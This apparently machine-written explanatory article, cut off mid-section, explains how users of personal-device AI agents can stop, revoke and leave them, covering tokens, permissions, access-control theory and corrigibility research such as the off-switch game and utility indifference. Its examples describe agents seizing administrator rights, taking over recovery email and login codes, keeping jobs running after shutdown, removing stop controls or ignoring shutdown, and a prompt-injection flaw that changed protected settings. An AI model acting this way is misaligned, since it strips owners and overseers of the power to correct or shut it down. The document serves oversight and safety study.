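# Keeping the Power to Stop, Revoke and Leave an AI Agent on a Personal Device

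## Agents on personal devices and what it takes to remain in charge of one

An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness, that lets it act on files, apps and accounts. The model produces text, including requests to open a file, click a button or send a message. The harness carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. Unlike a chatbot, which stops once it has answered, an agent can repeat this loop many times without a human stepping in. On a personal computer or phone, it does this with the owner's files, mail and logins.

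Current products differ in where the harness runs. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, runs on the user's computer and acts without waiting for a prompt, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The News International's *Google adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS* reported that Google's Gemini app for the Mac can work through local files, Mac apps and websites in the background while the user does something else. Claude Duet, which Anthropic is trying out with early testers, runs on a computer in the cloud, and The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reported that it can check a user's inbox and calendar every few hours while the laptop and phone are off. So an agent may run mostly outside the device and still have access to everything the device's owner uses.

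### The parts of an agent

The model has access only through the harness. In OpenClaw, the central part of the harness is a process called the Gateway, which handles message routing, authentication and sessions, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains. Because the operating system runs the Gateway as a background service, it keeps running after the user closes the chat window.

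The harness also keeps the agent's credentials, meaning anything that proves a right of access, such as a password or a key. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, warned that anyone who reaches a misconfigured OpenClaw web interface can read the agent's entire configuration file, including every credential in it. Krebs on Security reported that a cursory search found hundreds of such servers open to the internet.

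Two other parts matter because they can keep working when nobody is talking to the agent. One is the scheduled job, an instruction that the harness carries out at set times. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the scheduler runs inside the Gateway, not inside the model, and the Gateway stores the jobs in a database so that they are not lost in a restart. Some jobs run a command on the computer without calling the model, so telling the model to behave differently would not change them. Creating such a job requires administrator-level access to the Gateway, but the approval prompts that govern the model's own commands do not apply to it. The other part is the sub-agent, an extra model session that the main agent starts for a piece of a larger task. A sub-agent can still be working after the main agent has produced a reply, so OpenClaw holds back that reply until the sub-agents have finished.

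An ordinary app has narrower access than an agent and behaves more predictably. A photo editor does what its programmers wrote and mostly keeps to photos. An agent's next step depends on the text it has just read, and strangers write some of that text. Someone can hide instructions in an email or a web page in the hope that the model will follow them, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent's broad access makes this worse. A consultant writing in TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* argued that the main problem is that one assistant gathers access to systems that organisations used to secure separately, rather than the use of AI as such. Makers of agents present the same breadth as the point of the product. Anthropic's *Set up Cowork to work the way you do* advises users to connect a folder, tools and a browser "so Claude can reach what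 you reach".

### Accounts, permissions and tokens

A computer keeps a separate user account, with its own files and settings, for each person who uses it. Every program runs under an account, and the operating system uses that account to decide what the program may access. Some accounts have administrator rights, which let them change other users' access, install software and alter system settings. Linux and macOS have an account named root with the fullest form of these rights. The first account on a home computer usually has administrator rights, so many people work as administrators without having decided to.

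A program normally runs under the account of whoever started it. Copilot Actions, Microsoft's agent for Windows 11, has a separate account so that the system can tell the agent's actions from the person's, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The forum guide *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11* reproduces Microsoft text stating that only an administrator can switch the feature on, and that doing so switches it on for everyone who uses the computer. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, supports separate identities because an agent that borrows a person's login can reach everything that person can, and nobody can tell their actions apart.

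Permissions are rules about what an account or program may do. A Mac has two layers of them. File permissions determine which accounts may open a file, while privacy rules apply to each app, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains. The broadest privacy permission for data is Full Disk Access, which lets an app view, change or delete files across the system, though it cannot override file permissions. Permission to control other apps is separate. An app that can click and type in the mail program can send mail even if it has no access to the mail files. Apple requires the user's consent for this kind of control so that apps do not use it to get around the other protections.

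Apple has been tightening these rules because of agents. macOS 27.3, which was in beta testing in November 2026, lets a user give an agent access to Mail but not Messages, and make an app ask for permission each time, according to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. The changes apply only to new requests and leave existing permissions valid, as Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reported. Anyone who has already given an agent access to the whole disk therefore still has to revoke that access in the settings.

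None of this governs what the agent can do in online accounts, where access usually depends on a token, a digital credential that a service issues to a program so that it can act for a user without the password. When a user connects an agent to a mailbox, the mail service asks for consent and then issues the token, often in two parts: a short-lived access token and a much longer-lived refresh token, which the program trades for a new access token when the old one expires. Short-lived tokens are safer because a stolen one soon stops working, but Thakker pointed out that storing a refresh token with it undoes this benefit, and called the refresh token "a long-lived secret by another name".

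Because the service issued the token, only the service can cancel it. Deleting the copy on the laptop does not affect any other copy. An agent's own settings have a similar limit. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that they determine when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act in it, but do not change access at the source.

### One user and her agent

Ruth, an example user, has a laptop and a phone. She installed an agent on the laptop under her own account, which is the only one there and has administrator rights. She sends it instructions from the phone through a chat app. The agent has access to her mail, her calendar, one folder of documents and her password manager, which stores all her passwords in an encrypted vault. The agent also runs two scheduled jobs and uses one sub-agent.

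The right-hand column of the table lists the carriers. A carrier is anything that keeps access alive after the agent's process has ended.

| Connection | What the agent does with it | Carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reads, drafts and sends messages | Refresh token from the mail service |
| Calendar | Reads, adds and moves appointments | Refresh token from the calendar service |
| Document folder | Reads, changes and deletes files | Permission in the laptop's operating system |
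| Password manager | Fills in logins from the vault | Token from the password manager |
| Chat app | Receives Ruth's instructions and replies | Token from the chat service |
| Job 1, daily at 7:00 | Summarises new mail and the day's appointments | Schedule on the maker's servers |
| Job 2, Fridays | Sorts the document folder | Schedule on the laptop |
| Sub-agent | Reads long documents for the main agent | Its own session, with access to the folder |

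The two jobs run in different places by design. In Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, scheduled tasks run remotely by default and stay on schedule even when the computer is asleep or the app is closed. But if the user picks a folder on the computer for a task, that task runs only while the computer is awake and the app is open (Anthropic, *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*). Ruth's two jobs look the same in a list of scheduled tasks, but shutting the laptop prevents only one of them from running.

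### Stopping, revoking and leaving

Stopping an agent means preventing it from causing any further effects now. Revoking it means ending its access so that it cannot act later, and leaving it means ending its use for good while keeping one's device, accounts and data. People tend to treat all three as "turning it off", and many controls look as if they do all three.

Suppose Ruth notices on Thursday evening that the agent is sending odd replies, and forces its process on the laptop to quit. The replies stop, but she can't recall the messages already sent, because sending is a commit point, the moment after which nobody can undo an action. At seven the next morning, the briefing job runs on the maker's servers and reads her mail as usual. The stop worked, but it only ended the process on the laptop. Ruth hasn't revoked the agent's refresh token, so it is still valid, and anyone else who had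 copied it could use it too.

She then opens the security page of her mail service and cancels the token, so the morning job can no longer read her mail. But if the agent had been deleting files in the document folder at that moment, it would have carried on, because its access to the folder comes from a permission on the laptop, not from the mail token. Cancelling the token also does not retrieve what the agent has already read, so it may still have months of her mail. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reported that disconnecting an app from Duet stops new access but does not erase information already in Duet's memory. That information stays until the user deletes the history or resets the memory.

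Leaving can also fail in the opposite way, when an agent's access or credentials remain after the user has left. Suppose Ruth uninstalls the agent and closes her account with its maker. For Duet, deleting the account removes all stored information, including the records at Anthropic, but her password manager and chat service may still list the agent as an authorised program. If the agent ran entirely on her own hardware, as OpenClaw can, there may be no maker's account to close, but credentials may remain in a configuration file and any backups of it. Individual users rarely get an explanation as clear as Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, written for Claude Tag, an agent that works inside the office chat program Slack. It specifies separately what happens to the data when someone disconnects a workspace, uninstalls the app or deletes a channel.

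Leaving is also too slow to stop an agent in an emergency, since it requires an inventory of connections and probably takes an afternoon. The need for a faster way to stop an agent became widely known in February 2026, when a safety director at Meta could not halt OpenClaw from her phone while it was deleting her inbox.

### Final authority and lock-in

Whether Ruth can do any of these things depends on her position relative to the agent in the access hierarchy, which is the order of who may grant, change and remove whose access on a device and its accounts. The party at the top, if there is one, has final authority, meaning it can remove any other party's access without that party being able to prevent or undo the removal.

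The last part of the definition matters most. Suppose Ruth and the agent both have administrator rights. Ruth can remove the agent's access, but the agent can also remove hers, or restore its own from a second account it has set up. Neither has final authority, and whoever acts first may win. Administrator rights therefore keep a user in charge only if the agent cannot reach the same controls.

Final authority also has to be established separately for each system. Ruth might have it on the laptop but not in her mail account. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT agent can change account settings once it is signed in to a website, and in many accounts those settings include the password and the recovery phone number. The company that writes the operating system also has some control. In the Apple developer forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, a developer complained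 that macOS 27 lets users withdraw Accessibility permission, which allows an app to control other apps, even where their organisation set it centrally. If this one developer's account is right, a software update gave users, rather than their employer, the final decision on that permission.

Lock-in is the state in which the user cannot remove the agent's access, or can do so only at a heavy loss. In the first case, the agent holds rights that the user lacks. The second can arise even when the user formally has higher-level rights than the agent. If the agent has opened accounts in Ruth's name with passwords that only it holds, she can delete the agent, but she will lose the accounts too. This can build up over months of useful work without anyone intending it.

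Ruth has less control over the agent than she appears to have in the table. Five of the eight rows involve access that she could cancel at an outside service or in the laptop's settings, and two more are jobs that she could delete. But her password manager holds the logins for those services and the password for her laptop account. Unless a service also requires a code that only her phone can supply, an agent that can read the password manager can sign in as Ruth and open the pages where she would revoke its access.

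## What happens when the agent is the administrator

An agent that can sign in as Ruth can change anyone's access to her laptop and accounts, including its own and hers. Whether she stays in charge depends on a few of the many rights the agent holds. Computer scientists have a standard way of writing rights down, which makes those few easier to find.

### The access control matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes a table now called the access control matrix. Each row represents a subject, which is a party that can act, such as a user account or a running program. Each column represents an object that needs protection, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over the object, such as the right to read or change it.

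Subjects also appear as columns, because one party can have rights over another. Lampson began with an idealised system in which programs shared nothing and could only send each other messages. Nobody could keep control of a runaway program in that system, because there was no way to force it to do anything or to destroy it. He therefore treated programs as objects too, so that the matrix could record who may control them from outside.

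Some rights let their holder change the matrix itself. In Lampson's scheme, a party with "control" over another party may remove rights from that party's row, and the "owner" of an object may add rights to that object in anyone's row. A right can also carry a copy flag, which lets its holder pass the right on to others. Lampson included the flag because, without it, nobody could prevent a faulty program from giving its access away. An administrator account on a home computer combines most of these powers, so the example below merges them into one right called "edit". Whoever has "edit" over a row may add or remove any right in it.

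At the moment, Ruth and her agent share a single row on the laptop, because the agent runs under her account. Any right that she removes from that account she also loses herself. Suppose, then, that she has moved the agent to an account of its own, a step that belongs to setting up the device. The matrix now has two rows:

| | Document folder | Mail program | Ruth's row | Agent's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
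| **Ruth** | read, write | read, send | edit | edit |
| **Agent** | read, write | read, send | none | none |

Both have the same access to her documents and mail and differ only in the last two columns. If Ruth removes "write" from the agent's cell for the document folder, the agent can still read her documents but can't change them. It also can't restore the right, so Ruth has final authority on this laptop.

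### How one cell moves final authority

Suppose Ruth gets tired of adjusting the agent's permissions and lets it manage them itself. Only one cell changes, giving the agent "edit" over its own row. The change looks modest because the agent still has no rights over Ruth.

But she can no longer count on a permission staying removed. If she takes away "write" for the document folder, the agent can add it again. It might do so simply because the Friday sorting job failed and the model identified the missing permission as the cause.

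Ruth could remove the agent's "edit" right before anything else, and that would work if she did it in time. However, the right to edit a row covers every cell in it, including the agent's cell for Ruth's row. The agent can therefore go further:

1. It adds "edit" to its own cell in the column for Ruth's row.
2. It uses this new right to remove both of Ruth's "edit" rights.

The matrix then looks like this:

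| | Document folder | Mail program | Ruth's row | Agent's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | read, write | read, send | none | none |
| **Agent** | read, write | read, send | edit | edit |

Ruth can still open her documents and send mail, so she may not notice any difference until she tries to remove the agent's access and finds that she can't. She also can't give herself the right to remove it.

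Final authority therefore lies with the party that can edit everyone else's row and whose own row nobody else can edit. If Ruth meets only the first condition, the agent can edit her row before she edits the agent's, for instance while she is asleep.

Lampson dealt with a version of this problem in debugging. A debugger, which is used to find faults in another program, must be able to do everything that program can do, but the program must not be able to damage the debugger. Lampson suggested a "protected" right, which prevents the owner of an object from removing another party's access to it. He wrote that its most important use was to stop a program from taking away the debugger's access. A user who wants to stay in charge of an agent needs the same protection.

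Another early scheme, by Graham and Denning, builds a fixed order into the matrix. As Li and Tripunitara describe it in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, one subject has no owner, every other subject has exactly one, and ownership can't form a circle, so every chain of owners ends at the same subject. Home operating systems don't enforce such an order. Two administrators who can remove each other form the kind of circle that Graham and Denning's rules forbid.

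### Whether a right can ever reach the agent

The danger is easy to see in a table with two rows and four columns. But a real laptop has many thousands of files, and the agent can gain a right in several steps. For example, it may be able to change a script that a program with administrator rights runs every night. Ruth would like a test that determines from her current settings whether the agent could ever obtain "edit".

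Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no test can decide for every system whether it is safe for a given right. Their model records each subject's rights over each object in a cell of a matrix. A system has a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A starting matrix is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that did not contain it before.

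The test has to exclude trusted people's actions, since Ruth could hand over the right herself. Harrison and colleagues proposed deleting trusted people from the matrix before testing it. Li and Tripunitara objected that a right can pass through a trusted person's account even if she does nothing, so they kept trusted people in the matrix and excluded only the changes they start.

The proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Whether such a machine will ever reach a given final state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every machine. Harrison and colleagues represented each square of the tape as a subject and made each subject the owner of the next, so that the subjects formed a line. The symbol on a square became a right that its subject held over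 itself. The machine's current state became another such right, held by the subject whose square the machine was reading. The commands reproduced the machine's moves, creating a new subject whenever the machine needed more tape. A particular right appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state. A general test for leaked rights would therefore also answer the undecidable question about Turing machines, so no such test can exist.

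The question is decidable for some restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change. Such a command can't create a subject and give it rights at the same time, so the commands can't build a tape in this way. Harrison and colleagues also showed that the question is decidable if no command can create anything new, although answering it may take impractically long. Li and Tripunitara gave an algorithm for the Graham-Denning scheme whose running time grows with the cube of the input size. They called it a "myth" that safety is undecidable wherever owners decide who gets access. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, describes a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

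*Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) reports that Tripunitara and Li later corrected errors in several widely circulated early proofs about how hard these problems are. It still lists undecidability among the results of 1976.

The theorem rules out an algorithm that can tell for every arrangement whether it is safe, but it may still be possible to make Ruth's laptop safe and to prove that its particular arrangement is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared the theorem to a known result about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can still write a particular grammar and prove that it isn't. Real computers also have limited memory, which makes the question of safety decidable in principle, though not necessarily in a useful amount of time. The theorem has little bearing on the most dangerous case, in which the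 agent has root, the superuser account, because Ruth already knows that the agent can then obtain almost any right on the laptop. Harrison and colleagues left the superuser out when they modelled the Unix operating system.

The theorem rules out a tool that can certify every possible arrangement of permissions, so Ruth is better off choosing an arrangement simple enough to check. If there are two accounts, and the agent can't create accounts or grant rights, a person can check the important cells one by one. Each power to create or grant that she gives the agent makes this harder.

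### Four routes to lock-in without hostile intent

**The agent has the only administrator account.** Ruth could end up here by following good advice. Security guides often recommend doing everyday work in an account without administrator rights. If she asks the agent to set this up, it may create a standard account for her and keep the administrator account for itself so it can install updates without interrupting her. The laptop may well run better than before. She will probably discover the problem when she tries to remove a program and needs an administrator password she doesn't know.

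**The agent can write to the file that holds its own permissions.** In the matrix, this appears as an ordinary "write" in one file's column and looks no more dangerous than the right to change a saved letter, but it has the same effect as "edit". OpenClaw advises users to treat anyone who can change the Gateway's configuration as a trusted operator, so an agent that can change it is in effect its own operator.

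OpenClaw has tried to prevent this. According to its *Tool and agent permissions*, the tool an agent uses to read the configuration can't write to it, and the agent has to request other lasting changes through a separate tool. A human must approve the request if the agent has restricted permissions, but with Full Access, permitted changes go through without an approval prompt. The documentation also warns against giving the agent's file tools access to the whole home directory, because the configuration is stored there. However, GitLab's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026) described a flaw in these protections that let a model under prompt injection make lasting changes to settings reserved for the operator.

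Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows why it matters where a rule is kept. Anthropic explains that the harness enforces the permission rules, so instructions to the model influence what it attempts but not what it may do. One mode skips permission prompts, and Anthropic warns that this includes prompts for changes to .claude, the folder where a project keeps its settings. Anthropic says that rules forbidding an action still apply in this mode, and that a project's own settings file can't turn it on. Organisations can disable the mode through settings kept in specific system directories. Writing to those directories normally requires administrator rights, so an agent that has them can change these settings.

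**The agent holds the recovery email, the second factor or the password manager.** The matrix only works if the system can tell its subjects apart. Lampson's message system attached the sender's identity to every message itself, so no program could pretend to be another. An online service can't be that certain who is using it. It treats anyone as Ruth who can supply her password, a code from her second factor (an additional proof of identity, often on a phone), or a link sent to her recovery email, depending on what it asks for. An agent that can supply the right proofs can therefore use the permissions in Ruth's row of the matrix, without having a row of its own.

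This can easily happen for the sake of convenience. Suppose login codes keep interrupting the agent's work, and Ruth asks it to fix the problem. It moves the codes from her phone to the password manager and changes the recovery address to a mailbox it monitors. The interruptions stop, but the agent can now reset her passwords on its own, and she needs something it controls to reset them herself.

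**Nobody else knows how the device is configured.** Ruth may have all the rights in the matrix and still be unable to use them safely. Suppose the agent has spent a year arranging her backups, her home network and the programs that start with the laptop, without anyone writing down how they work. She can delete the agent's account in a minute, but she doesn't know whether the backups will continue or where to find the key that decrypts them. If the only copy of that key is in the agent's stored memory, deleting the memory makes the backups useless. The matrix doesn't show this risk because it doesn't record who knows how to do each task.

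### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

A permission limits the agent only if the agent can't change anything the permission depends on, which is often more than one setting. For example, the agent's access to Ruth's document folder depends on the rights of its account. The administrator account can change those rights, and its password is in the password manager. An agent that can read the password manager can therefore undo a restriction on the folder, even though the two seem unrelated. To check a control, Ruth has to follow these dependencies until she reaches something the agent can't change or imitate.

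A well-behaved agent may rarely misuse administrator access, but to rely on that, the user would have to predict what the agent will do after reading text that nobody has seen yet. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that no algorithm can predict in general whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, the question is decidable but still intractable. They also conclude that agents which are safe separately can be unsafe together, which matters for anyone whose agent uses sub-agents.

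Franco and Gershenson also apply their conclusion to guardrails and lists of allowed actions, which they say can only give imperfect safety. Limiting access still helps, because it reduces how much Ruth has to predict. If the operating system blocks the agent's account from writing to a file, the agent can't write to it directly, whatever program it runs. The remaining risk is that the agent finds a fault in the operating system or an indirect way to change the file.

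A better objection is that the agent may be a more competent administrator than its user. It can install security updates on the day they appear, and it probably makes fewer mistakes in the settings than someone who opens them once a year. Taking away its administrator rights would lose some of this benefit, but most of it doesn't require final authority. The agent can prepare a change and Ruth can approve it, as in OpenClaw's restricted runs. This works less well if she receives so many requests that she stops reading them.

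Lending the agent administrator rights is risky even for an afternoon, because it can use them to create a second administrator account or schedule a job that runs with administrator rights, perhaps because the task seems to call for it. The new account or job will remain after Ruth takes back the original rights. She would have to check everything the agent changed while it had them, and it may have been able to alter the logs she would need.

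### Pulling the plug

Ruth can dependably stop whatever is happening on the laptop by cutting its power, so there is a good deal of truth in the common view that these problems can't be very serious. The power supply isn't an entry in the matrix, and no right the agent has on the laptop can keep the machine running without electricity. Unplugging the laptop won't turn it off, because it has a battery, but holding down the power button usually will. Once it is off, every process on it ends, including the agent, its sub-agent and the job that sorts the document folder.

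Switching off the laptop or forcing the agent to quit leaves the morning briefing and the mail token in place. In his lecture slides on protection, Miller (1999) explained why taking back a right can be harder than granting it. If the system keeps a list of permitted users with each object, removing a name from the list works immediately. If a program holds the right itself, like a key, the only sure method may be to invalidate the key at the object, which Miller compared to changing the lock. The mail token works like a key, and if the agent controls Ruth's login or second factor at the mail service, having the laptop won't help her log in and cancel it.

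Ruth will also want to use the laptop again. When she switches it on, the operating system loads the same accounts and permissions and starts the same background programs as before. If the agent had the only administrator account, it still does. Disconnecting the laptop from the internet first may keep a cloud-based model from acting, but it doesn't give her an administrator password.

Her last resort is to erase the disk and reinstall the operating system. This usually gives her back control of the machine, though some devices require the previous owner's account to set them up. It also deletes everything she has not backed up. She may be able to save her files first by removing the disk and reading it in another computer, unless the disk is encrypted and only the agent has the key.

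How much control physical possession gives the owner therefore depends on what the agent can reach. If the agent runs entirely on one computer, has no outside logins, and can't touch the owner's recent backup, then switching off and reinstalling gives the owner nearly final authority over it. The owner loses an afternoon and perhaps a few days of work. Ruth, by contrast, could erase her laptop completely and her agent would still have access to four outside services.

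## Whether an agent will let itself be stopped

Holding down the power button works whatever the agent is trying to do. If the agent could interfere with a control, it also matters whether it has a reason to. Almost any task gives an agent some reason to keep running, even if it has no survival instinct. If Ruth switches it off halfway through sorting a folder, for example, the folder stays half sorted.

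Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction despite such reasons. The usual definition comes from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes it as saying that a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Soares and colleagues also wanted such a system to repair its shutdown button if it breaks, and to create only sub-agents that obey the button too.

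Most work on this question uses simple mathematical models. They treat an agent as if it assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A language model contains no such list of numbers, so these models can't predict how a particular product will behave. They do show what would give an agent a reason to accept a stop and how easily that reason can disappear.

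### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a single decision by a robot whose human can switch it off. On Ruth's laptop, the decision might be whether to delete a batch of files that look like duplicates. Let U be what the deletion is worth to Ruth. It is positive if the files really are duplicates, and negative if one of them is the only copy of something she needs. Ruth knows U and the agent doesn't, but the agent's goal is to do what is best for her. It has three options:

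- It can delete the files without giving her a chance to stop it, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her what it intends to do and wait. If she allows the deletion, the result is U, and if she switches the agent off, the result is 0.

Suppose Ruth always judges correctly. She allows the deletion when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. The agent doesn't know U in advance, so it averages over the values it considers possible. The expected value of waiting is therefore E[max(U, 0)].

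Waiting is worth at least as much as acting or switching off. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average, E[max(U, 0)], is at least E[U], the value of acting, and at least 0, the value of switching off. If the agent thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both, because it avoids the harmful deletions that acting would allow and keeps the useful ones that switching off would prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to a known theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

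The argument only works if Ruth's decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the agent would learn nothing from it, and waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. So an agent that regards a stop as something like a power cut has no reason to give her the chance to stop it. An agent that is sure what U is also has no reason to wait, because it can't learn anything from Ruth's answer. Waiting is then at best as good as deciding alone, and it is worse if she might make a mistake.

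### How much human error the agent will tolerate

People make mistakes, particularly when they answer a prompt on a phone while doing something else. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) describes a human who makes the wrong choice with a certain probability, which we call e. For simplicity, we assume that Ruth is as likely to block a good deletion as to allow a bad one.

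Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the deletion is worth +10 and a 0.4 chance that it is worth -20. Acting is worth 6 - 8 = -2, so without Ruth's answer the agent would do better to switch itself off. If it waits, she allows a good deletion with probability 1 - e, which contributes 6(1 - e), and a bad one with probability e, which contributes -8e. The total is 6 - 14e, which is more than 0 as long as e is below 3/7, so the agent will wait even for someone who is wrong four times in ten.

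Now suppose the agent is more confident, with a 0.9 chance of +10 and a 0.1 chance of -20. Acting is worth 9 - 2 = 7. Waiting is worth 9(1 - e) - 2e = 9 - 11e, which is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11.

| | Less confident agent | More confident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that U is +10 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance that U is -20 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value of acting | -2 | 7 |
| Value of switching itself off | 0 | 0 |
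| Value of waiting | 6 - 14e | 9 - 11e |
| Waiting is best if e is below | 3/7 (about 43%) | 2/11 (about 18%) |

A more confident agent tolerates less human error. At a 0.99 chance of +10, the limit falls to about 2%. When human error exceeds the limit, the less confident agent switches itself off, which is a nuisance for Ruth, while the more confident one deletes the files without asking her.

Sometimes the agent would be right not to ask. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a large red off switch. But the calculation uses the agent's own estimates of U and of Ruth's error rate. If it overestimates how often she is wrong, it will stop deferring to her too soon. Hidden text in an email could have the same effect by making the agent surer of what she wants or less trusting of her answers.

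Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, because it can't reliably choose which action to propose. The loss grows with the number of possible actions, and an agent with access to a whole laptop has a great many.

The game also leaves out the downside of asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies three assumptions behind the result: the players meet only once, the human is rational, and getting her feedback has no downside. In the second example, a perfect answer from Ruth is worth 9 - 7 = 2 to the agent. If interrupting her lowers the agent's payoff by more than that, the agent will act without asking, even though she never makes a mistake.

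Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their game, which is that the agent can learn more about U only from the human's decision. If an agent has another source, as Ruth's agent does in her mailbox, it may have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it can from that source, and then decide for itself.

The "CIRL" in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the more general framework behind the game, in which an agent learns what a person wants by observing her. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such an agent accepts shutdown under four conditions, including that the human never asks for it needlessly and that the agent knows everything the human has observed. Neither of these two is likely to hold for long with Ruth. She may stop the agent because she wants the laptop to run faster, or because of something she heard on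 the phone that the agent doesn't know about.

### An agent that is wrong about its goal

The agent in the off-switch game is uncertain about what the human wants but interprets her answers correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an agent that misreads her answers because of a programming error.

In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50 to the human, depending on her preferences. A safe action is worth 1. A working agent can infer her preferences from her instructions and choose accordingly. But there is a 10% chance that the agent's formula contains a sign error, which makes an outcome worth -50 appear to be worth 54. The risky action then appears to be worth more than 1 in either case, so the faulty agent will take it whatever she says.

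This does harm in 5% of cases and leaves her 2.5 worse off on average, while the most she can gain in any case is 2. Giving the agent the option to shut down doesn't help, because it still calculates that carrying on is better and so ignores her instruction to stop.

Carey chose these numbers as an illustration, so they don't estimate how often real agents contain such errors. But the objection seriously weakens the off-switch result as a safety guarantee. The theorem applies only if the agent's beliefs and its formula for utility are free of serious errors, and people most need a stop control when something else has gone wrong.

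In the same example, a switch that overrides the agent's choice works much better. If the program always shuts the agent down on command, the human can tell it to take the safe action and then shut down. She receives 1 if the agent works and 0 if it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But the benefit disappears if the agent can avoid the situations where the override applies. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the agent, together with an agent that has no incentive to remove it.

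### Making the agent indifferent to the switch

One way to remove that incentive is to reward the agent for shutting down. Carey shows that if the reward is large and fixed, an agent that works perfectly well will shut itself down to collect it. In 2010, Stuart Armstrong suggested a version known as utility indifference, in which the agent receives exactly as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. If finishing a task is worth 7 to the agent, shutting down is also worth 7, so it gains nothing by resisting shutdown or seeking it.

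Unlike the off-switch game, indifference doesn't require the agent to trust human judgement, but it also gives the agent no reason to protect the switch. Suppose Ruth's stop control is a small program that runs in the background, and she asks the agent to make the laptop faster. Removing the program frees some memory, which raises the value of the agent's work from 7 to 7.1. Keeping it is worth 7 whether or not she uses it, so the agent will remove it. If removing it lowered the value by 0.1 instead, the agent would leave it alone, so Ruth's safety depends on a trivial difference in value.

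Carey found that the same weakness extends to sub-agents. An agent indifferent to its own shutdown has no reason to make sure the sub-agents it creates can be shut down.

A stricter version continually adjusts the compensating reward so that the agent never gains or loses anything by avoiding the off switch. The agent then often values several actions exactly equally, so its preferences don't determine what it should do. A rule that it defers to the human in every tie would mean it hardly ever acted on its own, because there would be a tie whenever it could affect its chance of being shut down, and Carey left this problem unsolved.

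### Agents that learn from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn the wrong lesson from interruptions. Suppose it earns 10 points for sorting the document folder and 8 for tidying the calendar, but Ruth interrupts half of its attempts at the folder. If it learns from the points it receives, it will come to value the folder at 5. It may then neglect the folder or learn to prevent her interruptions.

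Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call an agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will take the best available action next, even if something else happened during training. In the example, it still values the folder at 10. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually came next, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, roughly summarizes the idea as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

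*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classes Q-learning's behaviour as a form of ignorance. The agent acts as if it will always be free to do the best thing in future, so it disregards the possibility that someone will change its software. This ignorance is harder to rely on in a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about people switching computers off. *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that an agent will by default resist being switched off if it understands that being off would leave its goals unfulfilled. Such an agent doesn't need to have been interrupted before.

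Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the two lines of work as complementary. Orseau and Armstrong ask whether interruptions distort what an agent learns, given some limits on how often they occur. The off-switch game is about whether an agent that has finished learning would let itself be stopped. For a laptop agent whose model doesn't change between tasks, the second question is the main one.

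### The shutdown problem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that show why this is difficult.

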